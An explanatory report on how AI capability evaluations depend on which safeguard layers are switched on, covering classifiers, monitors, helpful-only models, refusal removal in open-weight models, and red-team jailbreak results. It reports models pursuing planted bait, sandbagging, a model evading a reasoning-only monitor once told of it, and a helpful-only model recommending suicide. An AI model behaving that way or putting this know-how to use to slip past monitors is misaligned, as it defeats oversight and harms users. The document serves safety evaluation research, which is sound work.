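# Which layer of defense a capability evaluation actually measures

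## What stands between an AI model and a harmful result?

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, as does the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's survey of practice among large developers, the tests focus on abilities that could raise the risk of severe harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behavior. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

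Testers often examine a different system from the one the public will use. A product such as ChatGPT or Claude wraps the model in other software that checks who is asking, blocks dangerous requests, monitors what the model does and restricts what it can access. Each defense between a model's ability and a harmful result is a layer, and the set of layers switched on in a test or deployment is its configuration. Testers switch layers off on purpose, usually with good reason, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The resulting score holds for that configuration and may be badly wrong for another. Such tests also carry risk. In 2026, models being tested with reduced safeguards reached the systems of real organisations.

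Developers layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

### The layers in order

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one of the fullest public descriptions of a current set of layers. OpenAI published this safety document in September 2026 with what was then its most capable public model. The order below is somewhat idealized. Most layers apply once to an ordinary chat message, but the later ones apply again at every step when the model is an agent, meaning that it chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools.

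The first layer is account checks, which screen the person asking. OpenAI verifies the identity of security researchers and the credentials of biology laboratories, and gives those it accepts help that the ordinary product blocks. It also moves accounts that look risky to a stricter setting. Much of the effect of an account check therefore comes from determining which version of the later layers applies to a user.

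An input classifier then scans the request. A classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. OpenAI's works in two stages. A fast program checks only whether a message involves biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model then assesses any flagged messages.

The model receives the request along with a system prompt, a set of instructions provided before the conversation begins. The system prompt is part of the harness, the software that gives a model instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of an agent that files travel expenses. Its harness might require it to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or to get the user's confirmation before submitting a claim.

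Safety training is the layer inside the model. It makes the model refuse harmful requests and stay within limits. People try to get around these refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can also produce a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, for tests in which refusals would interfere.

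Tool permissions determine which of the model's attempted actions go through. A Claude user can set an action to always run, wait for approval or never run, so the agent might read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation. Requiring approval is a rather weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved about 93 percent of the prompts they saw and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

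An output classifier checks the answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also tracks patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer for a second check, then either resumes or stops it.

A monitor watches a model's actions or written reasoning and raises an alert or stops the run. OpenAI's monitor reviews the reasoning, actions and conversation together for signs that an agent has gone beyond what its user asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can finish before the monitor reacts, because the monitor runs while the agent is working. Coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. The monitor does not run on one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. On another, certain requests can trigger an alert, but the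 system cannot automatically pause the conversation.

Containment acts on the model's surroundings. In a test, the sandbox, network rules and credential limits keep the model's actions inside the test environment. Products use the same methods to keep an agent inside one folder or virtual machine. Containment does not depend on anyone's intentions. If a password never enters the sandbox, neither the model nor an attacker steering it can send it out.

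Human response is the last and slowest layer. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a problem, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Inside its research systems, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes before anyone stops the model.

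Control over these layers is spread across several parties, and the layers do different things to a harmful attempt:

| Layer | Who controls it | Effect on a harmful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Developer | Select which later layers apply |
| Input classifier | Developer | Suppresses |
| System prompt and harness | Whoever builds the product: the developer or a customer company | Suppress, by instruction |
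| Safety training | Developer | Suppresses |
| Tool permissions | User or the user's administrator, within what the product offers | Limit where the model can act |
| Output classifier | Developer | Suppresses |
| Monitor | Developer; some customers receive its alerts | Detects, and sometimes stops |
| Containment | Whoever runs the machines: developer, customer or tester | Limits where the model can act |
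| Human response | Developer's staff or the customer's security team | Stops what a monitor has found |

A suppressing layer hides an ability without removing it, so a cleverly worded request may bring it back. Anthropic groups system prompts, classifiers and training together because they shape what an agent tends to do without changing what it could do. Permissions and containment limit what an agent can do without changing what it tends to do. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot overwrite it, even if the agent is willing to.

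Detection is different because a monitor that only raises alerts changes nothing until somebody acts on one. Switching off a classifier during a test can raise the score sharply, but switching off an alert-only monitor may leave it unchanged, even though the deployed product would be more dangerous without the monitor. A monitor that can halt a run falls somewhere between detection and suppression.

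### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do when it tries and nothing stops it. Propensity is how often it does something in a given setting. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates the difference with a system that can write malicious code but does so only when someone specifically asks. A test of the system's coding ability would not measure this restraint, or vice versa.

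CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that a model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned, that is, without departing from what its user intended, while a model that breaks rules may be too weak to do much damage. The EU's Code of Practice also distinguishes capabilities from propensities. It requires developers to consider both as sources of risk, along with "affordances" such as access to tools, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Affordances are part of what this report calls the configuration.

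The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the aim of a capability evaluation as finding the model's upper bound. Testers run the evaluation before safeguards are added and use every available means to draw out performance, including further training, better prompts and extra software. This is called elicitation. The result is still a lower bound on what the model can do, as OpenAI says of its own results, because longer runs or better prompting might have drawn out more.

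A safeguard evaluation measures how much harmful capability users can still reach once the guardrails are in place. Testers work mainly with prompts, and the Forum recommends repeating the evaluation whenever the safeguards change or the model gains a new tool. A developer can use the capability result to decide which protections the model needs, and the safeguard result to judge whether those protections are good enough.

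A propensity evaluation puts the model in a situation where it could misbehave, does not ask it to, and counts how often it does.

OpenAI has used a single setup for all three purposes. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks, and planted bait in the surrounding infrastructure, so that a model could cheat by going after the bait instead of solving its task. The propensity results come from tests with no cyber safeguards in force. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56 percent of these tests and Astra in none, and added that the figures do not describe normal use.

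OpenAI's testers then told Astra to attack the bait, and some of the attacks succeeded. The earlier result of zero was therefore not evidence that Astra lacked the ability.

The third measurement tested the monitors. A monitor that saw only Astra's written reasoning caught every successful attack until the testers told Astra that such a monitor was watching, after which it caught substantially fewer. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all. These results measure a safeguard, but only that one layer in isolation.

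### One task, four scores

Tests of cyber capability often take one of two forms. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model earns credit by retrieving a secret string, the flag, hidden behind a weakness in a program or machine. OpenAI's models went from 27 percent on such exercises in August 2025 to 76 percent that November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. OpenAI has since retired its internal set because the exercises had become too easy to show differences between models. The other form, a cyber range, imitates a whole network, with several machines and user accounts and sometimes simulated defenders. The model has to complete many connected steps, from a first foothold to a final target, so a range is closer to a real intrusion than a single puzzle is.

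In this invented example, a tester builds a small test network of three machines, sealed off from the internet, with a flag on the last machine. The tester runs the model a hundred times in each of four configurations, always with the same plain instruction to fetch the flag.

| Configuration | Flags captured in 100 runs | What the score is a score of |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, all tools, no classifiers | 78 | Capability, as far as this elicitation drew it out |
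| Safety-trained model, all tools, no classifiers | 31 | Capability minus the model's own refusals |
| Complete product, as an ordinary user gets it | 4 | What the whole product lets through to someone who asks this way |
| Complete product, without command line or network tools | 0 | What the product can do under one customer's permissions |

As a measure of capability, the 4 would understate what the model can do and make it look nearly harmless, while the 78 would overstate what the public will get out of the product by about as much.

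The 31 is the hardest of the four to interpret because its 69 misses include both refusals and failures of ability, and the total does not separate them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises testers to check whether a low score comes from limited ability or from a refusal to engage. How refusals are counted can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. Astra scored 63.33 percent on questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, below the expert baseline of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. That adjustment is deliberately cautious, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. OpenAI's jailbreak tests also belong in this second row. They attack the main model without the production safeguards, and OpenAI states that they measure only one layer.

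Published figures show an even wider gap than the one between the first and third rows. In its ordinary configuration, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write code proving that a software flaw is exploitable. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access program for vetted defenders, it completed 92 percent. Configuration can also change which of two models scores higher. On requests to simulate attacks for authorized security testing, Astra scored 7.4 percent in the ordinary product and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8 percent. With Daybreak Blue, Astra scored 76.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66 percent. Someone who compared only the ordinary figures would have concluded that Astra, the newer model, was no better at this work.

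The third score also depends on how hard the user tries. The imaginary tester made a plain request, and a patient attacker with a stock of jailbreaks would probably capture more than four flags. Extra effort is less likely to change the zero in the last row, because no wording of a request can give the model a network connection it does not have. But that zero depends on the customer's settings, and if an administrator switches the tools back on, the score in the row above applies again.

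## What does a test with the safeguards removed show?

In a reduced-safeguard test, evaluators deliberately switch off one or more of the product's layers of defense. Safety training is the layer that most often interferes with measuring ability.

### Refusals counted as failures

Suppose a model can solve 60 of the 100 tasks in a test but refuses half of the tasks at random. It will refuse about 30 of the tasks it could have solved and solve the rest. A tester who counts refusals as failures will report a score of about 30 percent, half the true figure. If the company requires extra protections for models that score above 50 percent, it will wrongly conclude that this model doesn't need them.

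Leaving the refusals out of the count fixes the score here, since 30 successes in 50 attempts is 60 percent. This works only because the refusals were random. Real models tend to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, which may be harder or easier than the rest. The tester then knows only that the model solved 30 tasks, failed 20 and refused 50. The model might be able to solve as few as 30 of the 100, if it would have failed everything it refused, or as many as 80, if it would have solved it all. When OpenAI counted Astra's refusals on biology questions as correct answers, it used the top of such a range. Testing a version that doesn't refuse narrows the range, because the tester sees attempts at the 50 refused tasks.

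Refusals distort scores even more on long tasks, where one refusal can end the run. Suppose an attack on a test network takes ten steps and the model refuses each step 7 percent of the time, independently of the others. Only about 48 percent of runs will get through all ten steps without a refusal, although the model would seem to refuse rarely to a tester looking at single steps.

In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether two versions of Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign. The fully trained version refused, which was no evidence about its ability. The helpful-only version took part but fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need. This gave Anthropic some reason to think that the model was unable to do the task as well as unwilling.

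### Three versions that people call "without safeguards"

A helpful-only model comes closest to the description, but its score can still fall short of its ability. The testers may have had too little time or poor tools, and some refusals may have survived. The training that removed the refusals may have made the answers worse. The model may also have deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging.

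Anthropic has checked for some of these problems. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's description of how it drew 1,000 random transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of that model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. This kind of check takes little effort and can catch a refusal that a scoring program has recorded as a wrong answer. It is less likely to catch a model that underperforms without leaving signs in its text.

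Developers can also reduce refusals in one domain, such as cybersecurity, and leave the rest of the safety training alone. But real attacks cross domains. An intrusion might depend on a deceptive email to an employee, and a model that writes attack code may still refuse to write the email. The intrusion then fails, and the tester may wrongly blame weak hacking skills.

The easiest test to arrange uses the ordinary safety-trained model with only its classifiers switched off. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so the model still refuses as it was trained to. A low score may therefore reflect either refusals or a lack of ability.

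Labels do not always make clear which version of a model a developer tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted users. The card describes Mythos as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another. The second description fits the results better, because Mythos refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and Anthropic used a separate helpful-only variant for at least one test. A Mythos score on a task it might refuse is therefore not a helpful-only score.

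### Which version Anthropic tests for which risk

Anthropic also tests snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 came from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Testing early snapshots can reveal a dangerous ability before training ends, but the results are for a version of the model that nobody will use.

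For its September 2026 releases, Anthropic chose which model version to test based on the risk. The examples below come from the Fable and Mythos card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later.

| Model | Risk | Version tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Cyberattacks | Safety-trained, with relaxed safeguards | Beat Claude Opus 5 on almost every test reported |
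| Mythos 5.1 | Covert influence campaigns | Helpful-only | Reached the range for a higher risk tier, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive |
| Fable 5.1 | Jailbreaks | General-release model with its safeguards | No evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity |
| Opus 5.5 | Malicious use of agents | Safety-trained, without the extra production safeguards | Refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared |
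| Opus 5.5 | Covert influence campaigns | Helpful-only | More capable than Opus 5, slightly less than Mythos 5.1 |

Both Opus 5.5 tests used reduced safeguards, but they measured different things. The influence test used a helpful-only model because Anthropic wanted to know how well the model could run a campaign. The agent test kept the safety training on because Anthropic wanted to count refusals.

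Anthropic called the Mythos influence result inconclusive for two reasons that removing safeguards does not address. Scores were so close to the top of the scale that the test could no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, and the campaign's targets were simulated.

### The safety gap in open-weight models

The choice of version matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model cannot check accounts or force users to run a classifier. Safety training is the main layer of defense included in the weights, and users can remove it with further training.

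In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, measured how much difference removing the safeguards makes. They studied five sizes of Meta's Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They tested each model as released and again after removing its refusals.

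They removed refusals in two main ways. One was fine-tuning, a short round of further training, on just 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The other, refusal ablation, edits the weights directly to suppress refusals and needs no training. They also fine-tuned models on harmless examples, because earlier research had found that even this can weaken refusals by accident.

A direct measurement would have needed dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing those would itself be a risk. The researchers therefore measured ability and willingness separately. For ability they used nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons and hacking. They took whichever of the four letters the model rated most probable as its answer, so they got one even when the model would have replied with a refusal. For willingness they asked open-ended dangerous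 questions, 283 of them about biological weapons, and had another model judge whether each reply complied. They then multiplied the results:

*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate*

The safety gap is this product after the refusals are gone, minus the product before.

Accuracy on biology in the Llama family rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest. Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with dangerous requests from fewer than 5 percent of requests for most of the original models to up to 95 percent for the altered ones.

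A rough calculation shows why the gap grew with size. At 95 percent compliance, the product would be about 0.52 for the smallest Llama model and 0.81 for the largest. For most of the original models, it stayed below 0.05 at every size. Someone who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no change with size, even though the underlying ability was increasing. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in the Qwen models. They also found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the refusals removed.

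The researchers acknowledge that the estimate has limits. Multiplying the two rates assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones. If it does worse on dangerous ones, the estimate is too high. They tested only two model families, and neither had safeguards built to resist tampering. The models are also far weaker than those of late 2026. Astra's exploit-writing scores show a similar, newer gap, since they were far higher for vetted defenders than in the ordinary product. In that case, however, the developer relaxed the safeguards itself, and the scores count completed requests.

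### Side effects of helpful-only training

Some evidence suggests that a helpful-only model differs from the product in more than its lack of refusals. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which the company used for internal evaluations, recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. Nobody had noticed this behavior before. The researchers thought it was probably a side effect of the helpful-only training, and further training on harmless text written by people made it worse.

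The paper's main experiments suggest how this could happen. The researchers trained GPT-4o to give bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice, and it began to misbehave on unrelated questions too, an effect called emergent misalignment. When they mixed good and bad examples, the effect appeared once the share of bad examples reached a level between 25 and 75 percent, depending on the subject. Helpful-only training also rewards answers that an ordinary assistant would not give, so it could plausibly have a similar effect. The evidence on helpful-only training itself is thinner because it comes from preliminary work on one model, in which the researchers described the misalignment as mild.

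In the FAR.AI experiments, fine-tuning away the refusals usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points on the researchers' rating. The losses were smaller in larger models, and multiple-choice scores showed no such decline. Refusal ablation left quality about the same, so the damage depends on how the refusals are removed.

These changes can bias a test in either direction. If the training has made the answers worse, a helpful-only score understates what the original model could do. A propensity test may instead overstate the risk, because the helpful-only model may misbehave in ways that the product would not. Developers should therefore be wary of using one helpful-only model to test both capability and propensity. The changes also make it harder to isolate the effect of refusals. In the invented example of the test network, the helpful-only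 model captured 47 more flags than the safety-trained model. That difference is a fair first estimate of how many captures refusals prevented, but some of it could come from other changes from the training.

### A laboratory trial with the classifiers off

All the tests so far measure the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured what people could do with one. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

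The participants worked on five tasks. Three of them (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) formed a core sequence that modeled how someone might build a virus from its genetic code. The materials were harmless stand-ins. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to work out for themselves which supplies to request.

The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all with their safety classifiers off. Hong and colleagues report no other change to the models' safeguards, so these were presumably the ordinary safety-trained versions, not helpful-only ones. Refusals probably mattered less than they would have with a real pathogen, because the tasks were close to everyday laboratory work.

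AI access made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including cell culture (69 percent against 55 percent), but none of these differences was statistically significant. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, meaning success was less likely with AI, to 2.62 times.

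So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In this range, that would be a rise from about 7 percent to about 12 percent.

Because the classifiers were off, the low completion rate isn't evidence that safeguards work. It also doesn't show that the models lacked knowledge of biology, since leading models were already beating experts on some written biology tests. Much of the difficulty seems to have been in applying the models' help in the laboratory. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences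 and reagents for the assembly task.

The null result therefore measures how much mid-2025 models without classifiers helped beginners finish harmless laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, since users with better skills or tools might have got more help from the same models. But the trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder.

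According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic had earlier run a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude "with safeguards removed". This design comes closer to measuring how much an unrestricted model helps, but only with writing a plan. If its result differed from that of Hong and colleagues, the difference could be due to the safeguards, the task or the participants.

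Most of the models in the laboratory trial also came out before July 2025. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Mythos 5.1 did not exist when the trial took place, so the trial is weak evidence against that judgment.

### Why the score is a lower bound

A capability score is normally a lower bound. A model's capability is the best score it could reach with any combination of prompts, tools, time limits and further training, and testers try only a few of these. Success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a method the testers didn't try.

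The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to a test's result. If a model solves a task 5 percent of the time, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure. Someone who tries 20 times has about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked may need only one success.

Outside testers often have little time. METR, which evaluates frontier models, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the model's release and tested its capabilities on five tasks (METR, 2026). METR was assessing whether the model could speed up AI research, and it called its evaluation preliminary. After release, many more people can spend months finding better ways to use a model.

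The lower-bound argument depends on the successes being real. A score can overstate ability if the model saw the answers in training or found a way to cheat. A model can also score high on a small test by luck. Even a valid score is a lower bound only for the tasks in the test. Harmless questions about biology stand in for dangerous ones, and a simulated network stands in for a defended one. A model that does well on these substitutes could do worse on the real tasks.

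We also can't infer a rate of harm from the score. If a helpful-only model completes 60 percent of attack tasks, the share of its conversations that cause harm still depends on how many people try, what the remaining layers let through, and whether the people who get an answer can carry out the rest of the plan. The laboratory trial shows how much can go wrong at that last stage.

### Do these tests exaggerate the risk?

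Almost nobody will use the version of a model that the developer tests with reduced safeguards. The score therefore makes the model look more dangerous than it is when someone presents it as a forecast of what the public will do with the product. For example, Astra's exploit-writing score with vetted access is a poor guide to what ordinary users will get.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, and FAR.AI needed only 51 examples to do it. For these models, a test without safeguards better reflects what a determined attacker will have, and Dombrowski and colleagues argue that testing only with the safeguards on is misleading.

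One reason to test a closed model without its safeguards is that its weights could be stolen. Classifiers, account checks and monitors run on the developer's computers, so the thief wouldn't get them. Safety training would come with the weights, but the thief could try to remove it, as FAR.AI did. The helpful-only score is then a reasonable guide to what the stolen model could do. How much this matters depends on how likely theft is, which a capability test doesn't measure.

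Attackers can also get past safeguards without stealing anything, though this usually gives them less than a helpful-only model would. The jailbreaks that beat Astra's safety training in OpenAI's tests, for example, would also have had to get past the product's classifiers. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. These findings support treating the stripped score as a bad case for a closed model rather than the expected one. But they concern known attacks, and a new jailbreak could suddenly move the product closer to the stripped score without any change to the model.

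A test with the safeguards removed shows how much harmful capability the safeguards have to block, which is useful to know even if no attack ever succeeds. If a model cannot do something harmful, no classifier is needed to prevent it, but if it can and merely refuses, safety depends on every refusal holding. Who will get access determines which release decisions this difference affects, and there is a good case for publishing the score alongside the complete product's score. Vetted users of Mythos 5.1 and Astra already get a version with some of the safeguards removed.

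## What does a test of the complete deployed system show?

A full-system test evaluates the safeguards of the complete product, including every layer its users will encounter. It also measures how much effort someone needs to do harm with the product.

Developers had less need to test the complete deployed system while their models were weak. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described the usual argument for releasing a model: if it can't do dangerous things, it must be safe. Lawrence Chan of METR told the outlet that this argument would have to change once models could do such things. Developers would then need evidence that their countermeasures worked.

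By June 2026 Anthropic considered its new model too capable in cybersecurity and biology to give to everyone without extra protection, so it released the model as Claude Mythos 5 to selected users and as Claude Fable 5, with additional classifiers, to the public. It later split the release of version 5.1 in the same way. The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the development of frontier AI, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags something, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

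### How testers run one

The testers first choose a harm and write tasks that represent it. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote realistic cyberattack tasks, including developing ransomware and compromising a target system. It picked tasks that older, weaker models, at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed one, the likely cause was a refusal or a block rather than a lack of ability.

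Testers also have to decide who the attacker is. Usually it is a malicious user, but a control evaluation assumes that the model itself is trying to defeat the safety measures. Buck Shlegeris, whose organization Redwood Research develops such tests, compared them in Transformer to the way banks guard against dishonest tellers. A product could do well against malicious users and badly against its own model, or the reverse.

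Evaluators must also choose how much time, skill and access the testers get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. Government testers from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, received versions of the models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, documents explaining how the safeguards worked, and the scores that the classifiers gave to their attempts. An ordinary criminal would have none of this, so if these testers fail to get past the safeguards, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than a failure by outsiders would be. But the testers have much less time than attackers will have after release.

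Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, count the bypasses they find and record what each one required. How broadly a bypass works matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. A task-specific jailbreak works on only one task, so the attacker has to start again for the next.

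The effort needed to bypass safeguards is often more informative than the share of attempts that succeed, because an attacker who finds a working bypass can reuse or share it. AISI therefore tracks how long its red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. Between model generations, that time rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is a large improvement, but several hours is still less than a working day, and AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

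### Counting the legitimate requests that get blocked

A service that refused every prompt would pass a test that counted only harmful replies, so testers also need to measure how often the safeguards block harmless work. Anthropic sent Fable 5 a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave harmful replies to 3.1 percent of the harmful prompts and refused 0.01 percent of the harmless ones. In the consumer app, which adds a system prompt, harmful replies fell to 1.5 percent and wrongful refusals rose to 0.49 percent. Halving the harmful replies seems worth about one extra refusal per 200 harmless prompts, but a tester who reported only the drop in harmful replies would have hidden the rise in refusals.

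These refusal figures may also understate how much the classifiers affect harmless requests. If a classifier passes a harmless question to Opus 4.8, the user gets an answer from a weaker model, which presumably does not count as a refusal. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. In its early data, more than 95 percent of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8. The remaining sessions include both real attempts at misuse and false alarms, so false alarms caused a switch in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but the exact share is unknown.

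Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people, because attacks are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attack, and the safeguards stop every attack but also interrupt 4 percent of harmless sessions. They will then interrupt about 400 harmless sessions for each attack they stop.

### Attacks on Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic expected Fable 5's cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. Its own staff attacked them before release, as did AISI, the outside testing company Trajectory Labs, and members of the public in a bug bounty program, which pays people for the weaknesses they find.

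| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5 percent of tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one earlier jailbreak, and about five days looking for a universal one | Jailbreaks for several tasks, none universal |
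| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers |
| AISI | Fable 5 with its final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Harmful answers to single requests, then some steps of longer tasks |

The first row allows the cleanest comparison because Anthropic ran the same attacker, built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, against several models. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73 percent of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57 percent, each with the default safeguards of the time. The drop to 5 percent for Fable 5 can't be due to low ability, because Fable 5 is the strongest of the three. Anthropic added that some of the remaining tasks were simple and also had legitimate uses.

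The private bounty produced no jailbreaks and the public one produced two, but the private bounty involved far fewer attempts. If Fable 5 had been as easy to break as the system in the public bounty, 2,000 submissions would have produced 0.04 jailbreaks on average. The lack of jailbreaks is therefore almost no evidence that Fable 5 was harder to break. Bounty participants also had no access to the API, which lets a customer's own software call the model, so they could not automate their attacks as a real attacker might.

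Two of the six tests used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in, so they tested a closely related system rather than the product itself. Anthropic considers the safeguards on the two models similar, but part of the system reads the model's internal activity and has to be trained separately for each model.

AISI made the most progress against the final safeguards. It had a working jailbreak for single requests within hours, and two days later it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. It could not reliably get complete attacks and was still working on this when Anthropic released the model. AISI cautioned that it had spent much of the time adapting its methods to long tasks, so its two days are not comparable with the times in its other tests.

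### One model, two sets of scores

The two products also show how safeguards can change the result of an ordinary benchmark. Anthropic published these scores for Mythos 5, Fable 5 and the weaker model that stands in for Fable 5:

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
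| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Firefox 147 (writing working exploits) | 88.4% | Not published | 8.8% |

On the first two benchmarks, Fable 5, the public product, performs like Mythos 5, the strong model behind it. On Terminal-Bench, its score is closer to that of Opus 4.8, although Mythos 5 did all the work in nearly four-fifths of the trials. The benchmark's 89 tasks are ordinary coding work, but the safeguards triggered in the other 20.9 percent of trials, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of each one.

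Fable 5 would have scored 86.9 percent if its uninterrupted trials had matched Mythos 5's average and its interrupted trials had matched Opus 4.8's. Its actual score was 2.6 points lower. This could mean that the safeguards reacted to tasks that are especially hard for Opus 4.8, or that taking over halfway through a task lowers the success rate. Chance could also explain part of the gap, because Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 each ran 445 trials, and a score based on that many can easily vary by a point or two.

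In cybersecurity, the substitution is almost complete. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning flaws in a browser engine into a working attack. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 of a possible 300 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks and published no separate cyber scores for it.

A tester who ran the Firefox exercise through the public app would therefore mostly measure Opus 4.8. A score near 8.8 percent would be about right as an estimate of what the app gives an attacker who asks plainly, but it would understate what the underlying model can do by a factor of ten.

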